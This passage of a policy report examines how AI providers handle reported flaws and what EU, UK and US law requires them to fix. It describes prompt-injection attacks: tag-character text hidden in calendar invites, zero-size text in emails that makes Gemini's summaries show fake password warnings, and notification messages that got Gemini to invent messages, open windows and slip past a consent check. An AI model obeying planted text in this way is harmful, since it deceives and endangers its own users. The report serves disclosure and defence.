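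The most alarming result was an uncertain projection. The researchers projected that if there were 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering, an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of the target conversations on 17 models with no false alarms. But they had at most 11,716 unrelated questions per model, and a classifier that made no mistakes on any of them could still raise a false alarm in about 1 in 4,000 unrelated conversations. At that rate, it would raise about a dozen false alarms for every conversation it caught. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading of these projections.

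Even so, four companies acted within about four months, whereas only one of the four language suppliers that the Cambridge team warned in 2021 had acted by the following May. Any of three differences could explain the faster response. The fix adds filler in the software that sends the answer, so it doesn't require retraining a model. The flaw exposed private information, which security teams already treat as their responsibility. Microsoft's security response centre also helped to notify the other companies.

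### Hidden tag characters

Google received a report in September 2025 about another flaw with a simple repair, and declined to act.

Unicode includes invisible copies of the basic English letters, digits and punctuation, called tag characters. Each has a code point 917,504 higher than the ordinary character's, so the invisible h is 917,608. Tag characters can spell out a whole English sentence that a model reads and a person can't see, unlike the zero-width characters of the 2021 attacks, which broke words apart. Security researchers call hiding text this way ASCII smuggling, after the standard that defined the basic characters.

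The security company FireTail tried the method on six assistants in 2025, as Cyber Security News reported. In January 2026, FireTail (2026) published tests of a related trick that hides the instruction behind a visible emoji.

| Assistant | Read tag characters, 2025 | Fell for the emoji trick, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Yes | Yes |
| Grok | Yes | Yes, on the second attempt |
| DeepSeek | Yes | No |
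| ChatGPT | No | No |
| Claude | No | No |
| Copilot | No | Not listed |
| Meta's assistant | Not listed | No |

ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the tag characters, possibly before the text reached the model. That would fit the *Reverse CAPTCHA* finding that GPT-5.2 and Claude models can sometimes decode instructions in invisible characters. If the products do remove the characters first, customers who build directly on the models may not have this protection.

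In the FireTail tests on Google's products, the hidden text arrived in a calendar invitation. In vict0ni's example in *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, the calendar showed the title "Meeting", but Gemini told the user that the meeting was optional. Hidden text could also replace the organiser's name and the meeting link. The victim didn't have to accept the invitation, because Gemini read it as soon as it reached the calendar.

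FireTail reported a Gemini vulnerability to Google on 18 September, and Google replied that it would take no action. Android Authority had reported the refusal by 8 October. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reason, that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (tricking a person into doing something). Google added that a change would not make its users less prone to such attacks.

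Google has a point, because a stranger can also put a false organiser or a malicious link in an invitation using ordinary letters. But a suspicious user who opens that invitation can see the false details. When tag characters hide those details, the invitation looks harmless and only the assistant's account of it is false, so checking the original falsely reassures the user. FireTail makes the same argument about security staff who review prompt logs.

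The repair would also take little work. The main legitimate use of tag characters today is in a few emoji, such as the flags of Scotland and Wales, which a filter could recognise and keep. Microsoft had already fixed the problem in Copilot by August 2024, according to Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024). The report that prompted Microsoft's fix showed an attacker stealing data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, whereas FireTail's report showed Gemini misinforming its user.

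### Emails and notifications that Gemini reads

Google had already faced a similar question about Gemini's email summaries in Gmail. A researcher using the name blurrylogic found that an email could contain an instruction in white, zero-size text. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini added what looked like a warning from Google that their password had been stolen, with a phone number to call.

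Blurrylogic reported the flaw to 0DIN, which Mozilla founded in 2024 to reward people who find flaws in generative AI. 0DIN disclosed it on 4 February 2025, presumably to Google, and published it on 10 July, according to its *Google Gemini G-Suite Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025). 0DIN rated the risk as moderate because a criminal could send the email in bulk but each victim would have to ask for a summary and believe it. In Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025), an analyst said a criminal could reach thousands of people through one compromised newsletter or customer database.

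Figueroa (2025), in *Phishing For Gemini*, wrote that the technique still worked on the day of publication, although Google had introduced defences after similar reports in 2024. Google said that it was still putting some defences in place and had no evidence of real attacks, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini flaw exploited*. In 2024 it had dismissed a similar report as intended behaviour, according to an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database (*Google Gemini for Workspace Exposed to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, 2024). If that entry is accurate, Google went from dismissing the problem to working on it within a year.

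Figueroa, who manages the 0DIN programme, asked Google to remove invisible text before it reaches the model, visibly separate Gemini's own words from quoted material, and show users why each line was in a summary. Google's help page, *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, describes a different approach, in which Gemini may warn the user, leave out the suspicious part or refuse to use any of the content. A summary that leaves out a message can also mislead, the same trade-off that Hermon and colleagues measured in translation.

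The next report concerned Gemini on Android, which can read out notifications, including messages from WhatsApp, Slack and SMS. Anyone who can message a user can therefore get text to that user's assistant. At the security company SafeBreach, Or Yair found that such a message could make Gemini invent other messages, for example one from the victim's boss. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how the attack could also make Gemini open the victim's smart windows, join a Zoom call with the camera on or store a false fact in its long-term memory.

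Google had already added a defence after SafeBreach's earlier research on calendar invitations. Yair worked out by trial and error that this defence let Gemini take a sensitive action only if the user's last reply made sense as consent. The new attack made Gemini ask for permission in a language the victim didn't understand, then ask something harmless in English. The victim said yes to the English question, and Gemini treated the answer as consent to both.

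SafeBreach reported this to Google's reward programme on 17 August 2025. Google gave it high priority and on 14 November confirmed that an improved malicious-content classifier now stopped the attacks. SafeBreach waited until June 2026 to publish. The Hacker News (2026) reported that SafeBreach listed no CVE and that there was no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

The table sets these answers side by side.

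| Flaw | Reported by | Answer | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted traffic reveals topics | McDonald and Bar Or, June 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft made repairs; others declined or didn't reply | About 2 to 4 months |
| Gemini reads hidden tag characters | FireTail, 18 September 2025 | Google took no action | 20 days at most |
| Hidden text corrupts email summaries | 0DIN, 4 February 2025 | Google was still adding defences in July | More than 5 months |
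| Notifications control Gemini | SafeBreach, 17 August 2025 | Google improved its classifier | 89 days |

Google's researchers give other companies a stricter timetable than 0DIN gave Google. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, publishes its findings after 90 days if the software's maker has not released a repair. Under that policy, the email flaw would have become public on 5 May 2025, two months earlier than it did. The repair for notifications would have met the deadline with one day to spare.

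Four cases can't show how AI providers behave in general. Three of them concern Google, and researchers tend to publicise refusals and dramatic attacks more than routine repairs. The cases do allow one close comparison, between the FireTail and SafeBreach reports, which Google handled in the same autumn. In both, text from a stranger reached Gemini through an ordinary feature and changed what Gemini told its user. But SafeBreach also showed Gemini opening windows and starting a video call, and Google treated that report as urgent.

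### What a reward programme pays for

Google's rules for rewards draw the line in much the same place. The AI programme that Google opened in October 2025 pays for a prompt injection only if the attack has certain effects. Particle News listed the highest basic rewards for flaws in main products such as Search and Gemini:

| Effect of the attack | Highest basic reward |
|---|---|
| The AI takes a harmful action, such as unlocking a door | $20,000 |
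| Sensitive data leaks | $15,000 |
| The flaw helps phishing, theft of a model or manipulation of the model's context | $5,000 |

Google pays up to $30,000 for an especially good or novel report. Researchers had earned more than $430,000 for reporting AI flaws under its earlier rules, according to SecurityWeek.

The SafeBreach attack on smart windows resembles Google's door example, and the false memory probably counts as manipulation of context. It is less clear whether a false security warning in an email summary would count as helping phishing, since the warning is only text.

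Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why the company excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounties. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who performs it, so the harm to anyone else is hard to judge. Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide whether a slightly reworded request is a new jailbreak or a copy of one already reported. The number of such variations may be unlimited.

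These reasons are convincing for jailbreaks but only partly for text that a stranger plants, because a poisoned email clearly harms the person who reads the summary rather than the person who sent it. Duplicates are still a problem, since an attacker can reword a planted instruction as easily as a jailbreak, and nobody has found a complete fix for prompt injection. Google could avoid much of this problem by paying once for each new way into the model, such as notifications or invisible type, however many wordings work there.

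Google also distinguishes security flaws from abuse risks in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. A security flaw is a loophole that needs a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often part of a useful feature that should stay available with protection against large-scale misuse. An email summariser has to read messages from strangers, so a lie in a visible email is an abuse risk in this sense. White type of size zero is closer to a loophole, because Gemini could summarise only what the recipient sees and lose almost nothing. Tag characters in a calendar are closer to a loophole for the same reason.

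Other companies have set similar limits. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven AI developers in early 2024. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all ran bug bounties, and some promised not to pursue researchers who followed the rules. These promises mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account, and left out jailbreaks and attempts to make a model produce hate speech or misinformation. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its promise to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the new wording ambiguous.

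The study did not cover Microsoft, but the company seems to fix less severe flaws too. Microsoft rated Whisper Leak as only moderately severe and still repaired the models it hosts on Azure, its cloud service.

Judging a flaw by its effects lets a company deal with the most dangerous reports first. But the flaw remains unfixed until someone demonstrates serious harm, so a researcher who finds a new way into a model has to build a complete attack to get it fixed. The developers' terms of service discourage researchers from building one. Longpre and colleagues found that some might study harmless prompts instead of dangerous ones because they feared how companies would react. This finding came from informal conversations among people already doing such research, so it may not account for those the rules had deterred entirely.

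### Protection for people who test

In 2024, the terms of service of most major AI companies forbade much of this research, and a company could enforce them by closing a researcher's account or suing. To the knowledge of Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, an artist who was testing whether its images copied existing work.

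Such suspensions affect which systems people test. Much of the research concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download and attack on their own computer without risking an account. Translation services and search engines run only on the provider's machines, so testers cannot do this with them.

The threat of a lawsuit comes mainly from two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims over unauthorised access to a computer, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them against people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge researchers for good-faith security work, but companies can still sue. OpenAI has argued in court that the *New York Times*'s tests of its model amounted to hacking.

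Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary promises. Under one, a "legal safe harbor", a company would not sue anyone who tested its system in good faith and followed its disclosure rules. Testers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid harming users or looking at their data. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

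Under a "technical safe harbor", the company would also try not to suspend researchers' accounts. Longpre and colleagues proposed two ways to do this. Universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse through the accounts they authorised. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. Alternatively, a company could control access itself but run an open appeals process and restore wrongly suspended accounts.

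The main objection is that an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal promise depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards, so a malicious user gains nothing by claiming good intentions. This reply works less well for account blocks, because a company has to decide whether to block someone while the strange requests are still arriving. Boucher and colleagues sent roughly 50,000 altered requests to each translation service in 2021, and a modern detection system might well stop such requests.

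Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports the objection, since fraudsters who wanted to copy its models had abused its programme for security researchers. This is a reason not to give access to anyone who asks, but it supports having a university vouch for people it knows. However, a company could then choose only friendly partners, and independent testers like those who explored Google Translate might have nobody to vouch for them.

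Even if a company promised not to sue testers, it couldn't protect them from prosecution, for example for generating illegal images. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, therefore took the proposal to the US government.

Companies have adopted less than the proposals ask for. In February 2025, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer of general AI models offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. In January 2026, the bug bounty firm HackerOne published a standard promise that its clients can adopt. According to HackerOne, a company that signs up treats good-faith AI research as authorised, doesn't sue, waives some of its terms of service and supports the researcher if someone else sues over the work. CyberScoop reported that HackerOne presents the promise as a successor to the Justice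 Department's policy and to HackerOne's earlier promise for security research.

This promise provides most of the legal protection that Longpre and colleagues wanted. It applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a shop can't authorise tests of the Google or Microsoft translator on its website. The announcement did not mention suspended accounts. It listed Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but named no companies that had adopted the promise.

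### One report for many providers

Researchers with legal protection still have to notify every supplier. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) defines a disclosure as large-scale when it involves five or more suppliers, and reports that such disclosures can become complicated and stressful. FireTail listed too few affected assistants to meet that threshold, but Whisper Leak easily passed it.

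Security researchers already have a common system for such cases, VINCE, the CERT/CC message board that connected the Trojan Source suppliers. FIRST, an international association of security teams, has also published guidelines for reporting one flaw to many suppliers. In 2017, the researchers who broke the encryption used by most wifi networks identified at least six affected suppliers, and the number grew to 84 after CERT/CC joined.

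AI providers could use the same platform for flaws like Whisper Leak, a weakness in how services send answers that affects many companies and can be fixed in the same way at each. Microsoft's security response centre did some of this work in 2025, but Microsoft competes with the companies it notified, and some might respond more readily to a neutral coordinator. The hidden tag characters would also have suited a shared report, because Google, xAI and DeepSeek could have learned from the companies whose assistants already removed them.

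A shared reporting channel would not guarantee fixes. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos cite a 2023 disclosure to makers of software that checks the routes internet traffic takes. Five makers released fixes, two did not, and one stopped supporting its product. The mixed response to Whisper Leak is therefore not unique to AI companies.

Sending a report to more recipients also increases the risk that details leak before anyone has a repair. This matters most for prompt injection, where each company has to build its own defences and a new wording may get past them. Companies could also object that publicity helps attackers. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that keeping a system's design secret can slow attackers. But a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and publication teaches other designers what to avoid. Coordinated disclosure addresses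 the objection by delaying publication, and SafeBreach published more than six months after Google's repair.

Delaying publication doesn't help when a company says at the start that it won't fix the problem. FireTail published its findings on tag characters after Google refused to make a fix, warning Gemini's users but also showing attackers which assistants to try. Under a shared system, a coordinator could at least have passed the report to xAI and DeepSeek first, then published a note with each company's response, as CERT/CC does for ordinary software.

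## Who is obliged to fix a deployed text system

Google was free to decline FireTail's report because its reward programme is voluntary. *Get Ready*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026), explains that companies have mostly handled reported flaws through voluntary cooperation. Since September 2026, EU law has required the makers of some software to report flaws that attackers are using, and from December 2027 it will also require them to repair flaws. Whether these duties apply to a translation system depends on how people reach it.

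The payment message whose account number changes in translation is a good test case. Suppose someone alters a landlord's English message so that the screen shows the landlord's real account number but the French translation gives another one, and the tenant pays €2,000 into the wrong account. The tenant might have pasted the message into the free Google Translate website, or the tenant's bank might have translated it inside its own app, using an interface it buys from Google or Microsoft.

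In both versions the person who altered the message owes the money back, but victims rarely recover it from a fraudster. The table shows everyone else's legal position in the EU in early December 2026.

| | Free website | Bank's app |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prevent it | Google, but only under general consumer law | The bank, under financial rules now and product security rules from December 2027 |
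| Who must report it | Probably nobody | The bank, if attackers are exploiting the flaw |
| Who must repair it | Google, if consumer law applies | The bank must protect its app; the provider's duty depends mainly on the contract |
| Who pays | Usually the tenant | The tenant or the bank; the provider owes the bank little |

### The free website

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's security law for hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. The European Commission published guidance on it on 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Act covers software that users download, install or otherwise receive to run themselves. It usually does not cover software that runs remotely. Heuking (2026), a German law firm, writes that the Act covers an app from an app store, but that a pure web application is not in itself a product.

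Google Translate is also a phone app, and free apps count as products under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) if a company supplies them commercially. The app gets its online translations from Google's servers. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* summarises three tests for whether such servers are part of the product: the processing is remote, the product would lose a function without it, and the manufacturer is responsible for the software's design. Google's translation servers appear to pass all three. Google may therefore owe a duty to a tenant who used the app but not to a neighbour who used the website, even if both messages went to the same model.

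Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer has had 24 hours to warn the authorities after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The duty also covers products already on sale, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). It applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, so a demonstration by researchers, like the one in 2021, doesn't count. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also fix flaws without delay, normally for at least five years.

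Google could argue that its translator has no flaw. The Act requires products to protect data against changes that the user did not authorise, and the translator copied the digits in the order the message stored them. The tenant would answer that people read what is on the screen. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

Article 15 of the AI Act describes this kind of attack much more closely. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers must make their systems resilient to inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. But the article covers only high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness, and translation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Even a tool that translates documents ahead of a high-risk decision is usually exempt, because the Act's recitals (its explanatory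 notes) give translating initial documents as an example of a merely preparatory task.

Article 15 has no practical force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then, except those meant for public authorities, are exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

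Article 55 applies to the makers of the largest general-purpose models, a group that almost certainly includes Google and OpenAI. They must test their models against attack, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). But a systemic risk is one that could cause large-scale harm across the EU, and a few misdirected payments are not harm on that scale. A model that can only translate, like those behind Google's classic version, isn't a general-purpose model, so Article 55 doesn't cover it.

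The Digital Services Act has the same limit. It requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess systemic risks every year and reduce them. The Commission designated Google Search and Bing in April 2023, but not Google Translate. The Act therefore applies more directly to false pages in search results than to the tenant's message. It could also apply to false claims in AI Overviews if they were common enough to threaten public health or elections. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility under the AI Act for AI built into these search engines. The Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues.

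For the website, the closest thing to a duty to repair is in an older consumer law, the Digital Content Directive. Since 2022, companies that supply digital services to consumers have had to keep them as functional and secure as people can reasonably expect. The rule also covers free services if the consumer provides personal data that the company uses for more than running the service. If a service falls short, the consumer can demand a free repair. The tenant would have to prove that a reasonable person expects a translator to preserve the number on the screen, which seems a fair expectation. The directive leaves compensation to national law.

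The tenant will probably get nothing from the bank either. Under EU payment law, a bank that pays the account number its customer entered has carried out the payment correctly and only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to compare the payee's name with the account holder's before a transfer. If the tenant entered the landlord's name, the bank should have warned that it didn't match. The bank must refund the payment if it skipped the check, but the tenant bears the loss after ignoring a warning.

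This check works in any language and doesn't depend on the translator. European account numbers also contain two check digits, so about 96 of every 97 random rearrangements are invalid. Direction-control characters can only rearrange digits, so a thief would need an account whose number is a valid rearrangement of the landlord's. The payment system therefore makes this fraud much harder than the four-digit example suggests.

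### The bank's app

A March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) includes a detailed example of a banking app, in which the app is a product under the Act and the bank is its manufacturer. The final version keeps the example, and Noerr's *EU Commission sets out details of the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that it gives the banking sector specific guidance. The guidance isn't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

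In the draft's example, the bank wrote the software that receives payment orders, so that software is part of the product. An outside company wrote and runs the customer-support chat and sells the same service to others, so the bank has to treat the chat like a bought component. The Commission suggests that an attacker might use the chat to impersonate the bank or deliver malicious content. The bank must therefore isolate the chat from its core functions, control the flow of data and validate the content.

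A bought translation interface fits this description closely. From December 2027, the bank will have to assess the risk of a wrong translation, guard against it in the app and examine the supplier's security. The Commission also suggests that manufacturers write security guarantees into their contracts, including a promise that the supplier will handle flaws adequately. If the supplier changes its service and the guarantees are no longer enough, the bank may have to add protections or find another supplier.

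The bank could not catch this error by comparing the numbers in the message with those in the translation, because the stored message and the French text both contain 4321. Only the number on the screen differs. The bank would have to apply the control characters before comparing, or reject messages that have them next to digits. It would be safer still to ask for the account number in a separate field and never take it from translated text.

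The technology industry's reason for putting this duty on the bank is that a company should not become a manufacturer under the Act just because it supplies a cloud service to one, as DIGITALEUROPE argues in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (2025). The draft guidance takes the same position. Even if a provider built a translator solely for the bank and to its specifications, the software would count as part of the bank's product, and the bank would remain responsible for it as the manufacturer.

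Banks already have duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to manage IT risks, monitor their systems and control outsourcing strictly, according to PayTechLaw's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A bank remains fully responsible for services it buys from other companies. It must also report major IT incidents to its supervisor, but one tenant's loss of €2,000 would be unlikely to count as major. AFME, a trade association for European banks and other financial firms, wants the Commission to drop any duties under the Cyber Resilience Act that duplicate DORA, or at least to accept proof of compliance with one law as proof for the other.

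DORA also allows EU financial supervisors to oversee the technology companies that many banks rely on. In November 2025 they put Google Cloud and Microsoft on the first list of these companies. They can ask for information, inspect and make recommendations, but they focus on whether a failure could disrupt the financial system, so they would be more likely to look at an outage than at a mistranslated message.

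The tenant's claim is stronger in this version because EU payment law protects a bank that follows an account number supplied by the customer, and here the bank's own app supplied the wrong one. The tenant could argue that the bank broke its contract, and the bank could answer that the tenant saw the number and approved the payment. If the bank loses, it can seek compensation from its supplier, but their contract will probably limit the amount.

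### A wrong payment and a wrong dose

The EU is also replacing its law on defective products, which makes manufacturers pay for harm even if they were not careless. The new law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers online software, including AI systems, whether or not people pay for it. It applies to products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December by the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026).

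The tenant would still get nothing under the directive, which compensates people for injury, damage to their property and loss of their data. Sending money to the wrong person is a purely financial loss, which does not trigger liability on its own. A business that lost money would have no claim either, because the directive protects only individuals.

If the altered message was about medicine, and a patient fell ill after taking 21 milligrams instead of 12, the patient could claim against the translation provider. The recitals describe a product as defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and a security weakness can make it defective. A notice that translations may contain errors would not protect the provider, because warnings can't make an unsafe product safe. The provider also could not rely on a contract term excluding liability to the injured person. The service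 remains within the provider's control after release because the provider can update the software at any time.

The provider's best defence is probably that a translation is information, and information is not a product. The directive doesn't apply to the content of an e-book, for example, so a reader cannot use it to claim for a false statement in one. The patient would answer that the defect was in the software, which turned a safe dose into a dangerous one. The directive covers harm from running software, which helps the patient, but the courts still have to decide how to distinguish software from information.

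If the patient had read the translation in a pharmacy's app, the pharmacy could also be liable, because it built the translator into its product. In Germany, the patient could ask the court to order the translation provider to disclose evidence even if the patient had sued only the pharmacy. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that parliament added this power over outside companies late in the process. A manufacturer that refuses to disclose evidence when it is sued faces a presumption that its product is defective, but an outside company that refuses does not.

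Germany published its law on 27 October. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). It's also unclear how the start date applies to a service that opened in 2006 and has changed constantly since. A new model might count as a new product, but a small update probably would not.

### Britain and the United States

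Neither Britain nor the United States has a general law like the AI Act that requires a translation system to withstand altered text. Britain's product security law, in force since April 2024, covers connected consumer devices such as phones and smart speakers, but not websites. Britain's product liability law dates from 1987 and doesn't clearly cover online software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, began reviewing it in 2025.

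Britain treats victims of payment fraud more generously. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers up to £85,000 per claim when fraudsters trick them into sending money to the wrong person within the UK. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, but that would be hard to argue when nobody could see the characters. A British tenant could therefore recover the €2,000 in either version of the case. The scheme would not require the translation provider to reimburse the banks.

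In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers or treat them unfairly, including by neglecting security, but it would need to identify a misleading claim or a serious, avoidable injury to consumers. State courts disagree about whether software is a product, and most limit lawsuits over purely financial losses. Under the commercial code that governs wire transfers, a bank may rely on the account number if it doesn't know that the payee's name and account number belong to different people. Under these rules, an American tenant would probably bear the loss.

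### What Google and Microsoft promise customers

A bank that has refunded a tenant may want its translation provider to share the cost. The standard terms that Google and Microsoft have used for their cloud services exclude liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and limit each company's total liability to roughly what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months.

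Google has charged $20 for every million characters it translates, and Microsoft $10. The payment message has 26 characters, so a bank that translated a million such messages in a year would pay Google $520 or Microsoft $260. Even if the bank proved that the provider was at fault, it could recover no more than those fees, which are less than the tenant lost on a single payment.

Both companies also offer service level agreements, which give customers credits when a service is unavailable for too long. These agreements cover availability rather than accuracy, so an interface that promptly returns a wrong account number still meets its target.

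Google's standard terms also prohibit customers from using its cloud services where a failure could lead to death or injury. The pharmacy in the example might have broken that rule, which would weaken its claim against Google. The breach wouldn't defeat the patient's claim, because the patient never agreed to the contract.

There are good reasons for such limits. A provider that earns a twentieth of a cent from a message can't know whether it is a joke or a million-euro payment. If the provider had to insure every use, it would charge everyone more, including people translating menus. A bank knows the value of each payment and can insure against losses. Large banks can also negotiate better terms, and DORA requires their contracts to include certain clauses, such as one obliging the supplier to help after an incident.

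Users of the free website cannot negotiate its terms. Google's American consumer terms have limited its liability to $200 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. In Europe, consumer law overrides unfair terms, so the tenant's main obstacle is proving that Google owed a duty.

### Why the company that can repair may not pay

Ross Anderson, who co-wrote *Trojan Source*, spent much of his career on this problem. In a 2001 paper on the economics of security, he argued that systems often fail because the people who could protect them don't suffer when they fail. His best-known example was cash machine fraud. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong, while British customers generally had to prove the bank wrong. British banks nevertheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud, because staff who could dismiss complaints grew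 careless.

Altered text creates a similar problem for translation services. Suppose 500 businesses use the same interface and each loses an average of €2,000 a year to altered messages, or €1 million in total. The provider could fix the flaw for all of them for €200,000, while a business could build its own filter for €3,000.

No business will pay €3,000 for a filter to avoid a loss of €2,000. The provider won't spend €200,000 on a repair either, because it loses almost nothing from the flaw. So the flaw remains, although repairing it would cost a fifth of the damage. Making the businesses liable to their own customers doesn't help, since they already bear the loss and still have no reason to build a filter. The provider would make the repair if it had to pay more than a fifth of the damage, or if enough customers threatened to leave.

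The businesses could share the cost of the repair, but each would be tempted to let the others pay, and most don't know they have the same problem. A victim who checks the original message sees the correct number and may blame the landlord or their own typing. Losses that nobody traces to the translator put no pressure on its provider.

The figures are invented, and different ones could reverse the answer. If the repair damaged ordinary Arabic or Hebrew translations, it might cost more than €1 million, and the provider would be right to leave the flaw unfixed. Nobody has measured how much money people lose to altered translations. There is no public evidence of a real theft by this method, which plausibly explains why providers have given the flaw low priority.

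### Where the duty should lie

Economists who study liability usually start with the provider. In 2000 Hal Varian, who later became Google's chief economist, argued that the law should put liability on whoever can best manage the risk. Only Google can change Google Translate, and one repair would protect everyone who uses it. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy applied the same principle to software by proposing to shift the burden from users and small businesses to the companies best placed to reduce risks. Congress did not turn the proposal into a general software liability law.

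The main objection to unlimited liability is that the provider doesn't know what people use its translations for. It can repair a known flaw for everyone, but it can't promise that no wording will ever mislead the model. Such liability might also lead it to withdraw free translation or refuse to translate numbers. A narrower duty would avoid this by requiring the provider to repair known flaws that have a practical fix, and to pay for losses only if it had ignored a report.

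Responsibility could instead lie with the maker of the underlying model. EU legislators regulated general-purpose models partly because many products depend on the same one, so a weakness in it can spread to all of them. Model makers must also tell companies that build on their models about the models' abilities and limits. The case for holding the maker responsible is stronger for prompt injection, because only the maker can train a model to resist planted instructions.

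The account number is a different kind of problem because the provider can fix it without retraining the model. Google is both provider and model maker for its own translation service, so the distinction matters mainly for companies that build translators on someone else's model. Such a company would have less reason to clean the text if it could blame the model maker for everything.

Under the European Commission's guidance, the customer is responsible for a large share of the work. A bank, for example, knows that a string of digits is an account number, what a mistake would cost and how to ask for the number more safely. It also has a direct relationship with the person who might lose money. Google has neither this knowledge nor this relationship when it receives a line of text from the bank's server.

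A bank has engineers and lawyers, but a small shop that translates its messages through the same interface may have neither. Customers also can't inspect the model, and they may not hear about a flaw that researchers have reported only to the provider. If every customer writes its own filter, some filters will fail, as the simple number comparison did. The draft guidance encourages manufacturers to make sure their cloud suppliers tell them about changes to the service. It would work better if suppliers also had to tell them about known flaws.

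Another answer is to change the Unicode standard, which defines the direction-control characters. The makers of Node.js came close to this position in 2021 when they said that a standard required them to accept the characters. Changing Unicode would help translation services, search engines and compilers at once, and would end the argument among their makers about who should act first.

People who mix Arabic or Hebrew with English need bidirectional control characters, and Unicode's stability policy forbids removing any character from the standard. The Unicode Consortium can publish advice and lists of risky characters, but it can't make Google use them, and it doesn't run a service that a victim could sue over. Clearer rules on how software should read text with these characters would still help courts decide what a careful provider ought to have done.

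The user could also bear some responsibility, since they can check the payee's name and call the landlord before sending €2,000. Google made a related argument when it told FireTail that fixing the calendar flaw would not make people less prone to deception. If users were reimbursed for every loss, some would take less care. Basic caution also protects people against lies in ordinary letters, which no translation provider can remove.

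This is a weak reason to leave a known flaw in place. The tenant used a translator because they couldn't read the original, and comparing the two texts would have meant trusting the screen the attacker had prepared. Anderson's cash machine example suggests what happens when institutions can blame the customer. Under the new product liability rules, providers can't take that approach to injuries, because they have to plan for users' foreseeable mistakes.

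These answers can be combined. The law firm Matheson suggests one way in its advice to Irish medical companies, which is to settle who can change each digital element that affects safety, who reviews its performance and who decides when to act. For the bank's app, the provider can change the translator and the bank can review how it performs on payment messages. Standard contracts leave the decision to act with the provider, which has the least to lose. A bank could change that by requiring the provider to repair a reported flaw within 90 days or pay for any losses that follow. The tenant who used the free website has no contract that could include this requirement, so only legislation or a regulator could set the deadline.
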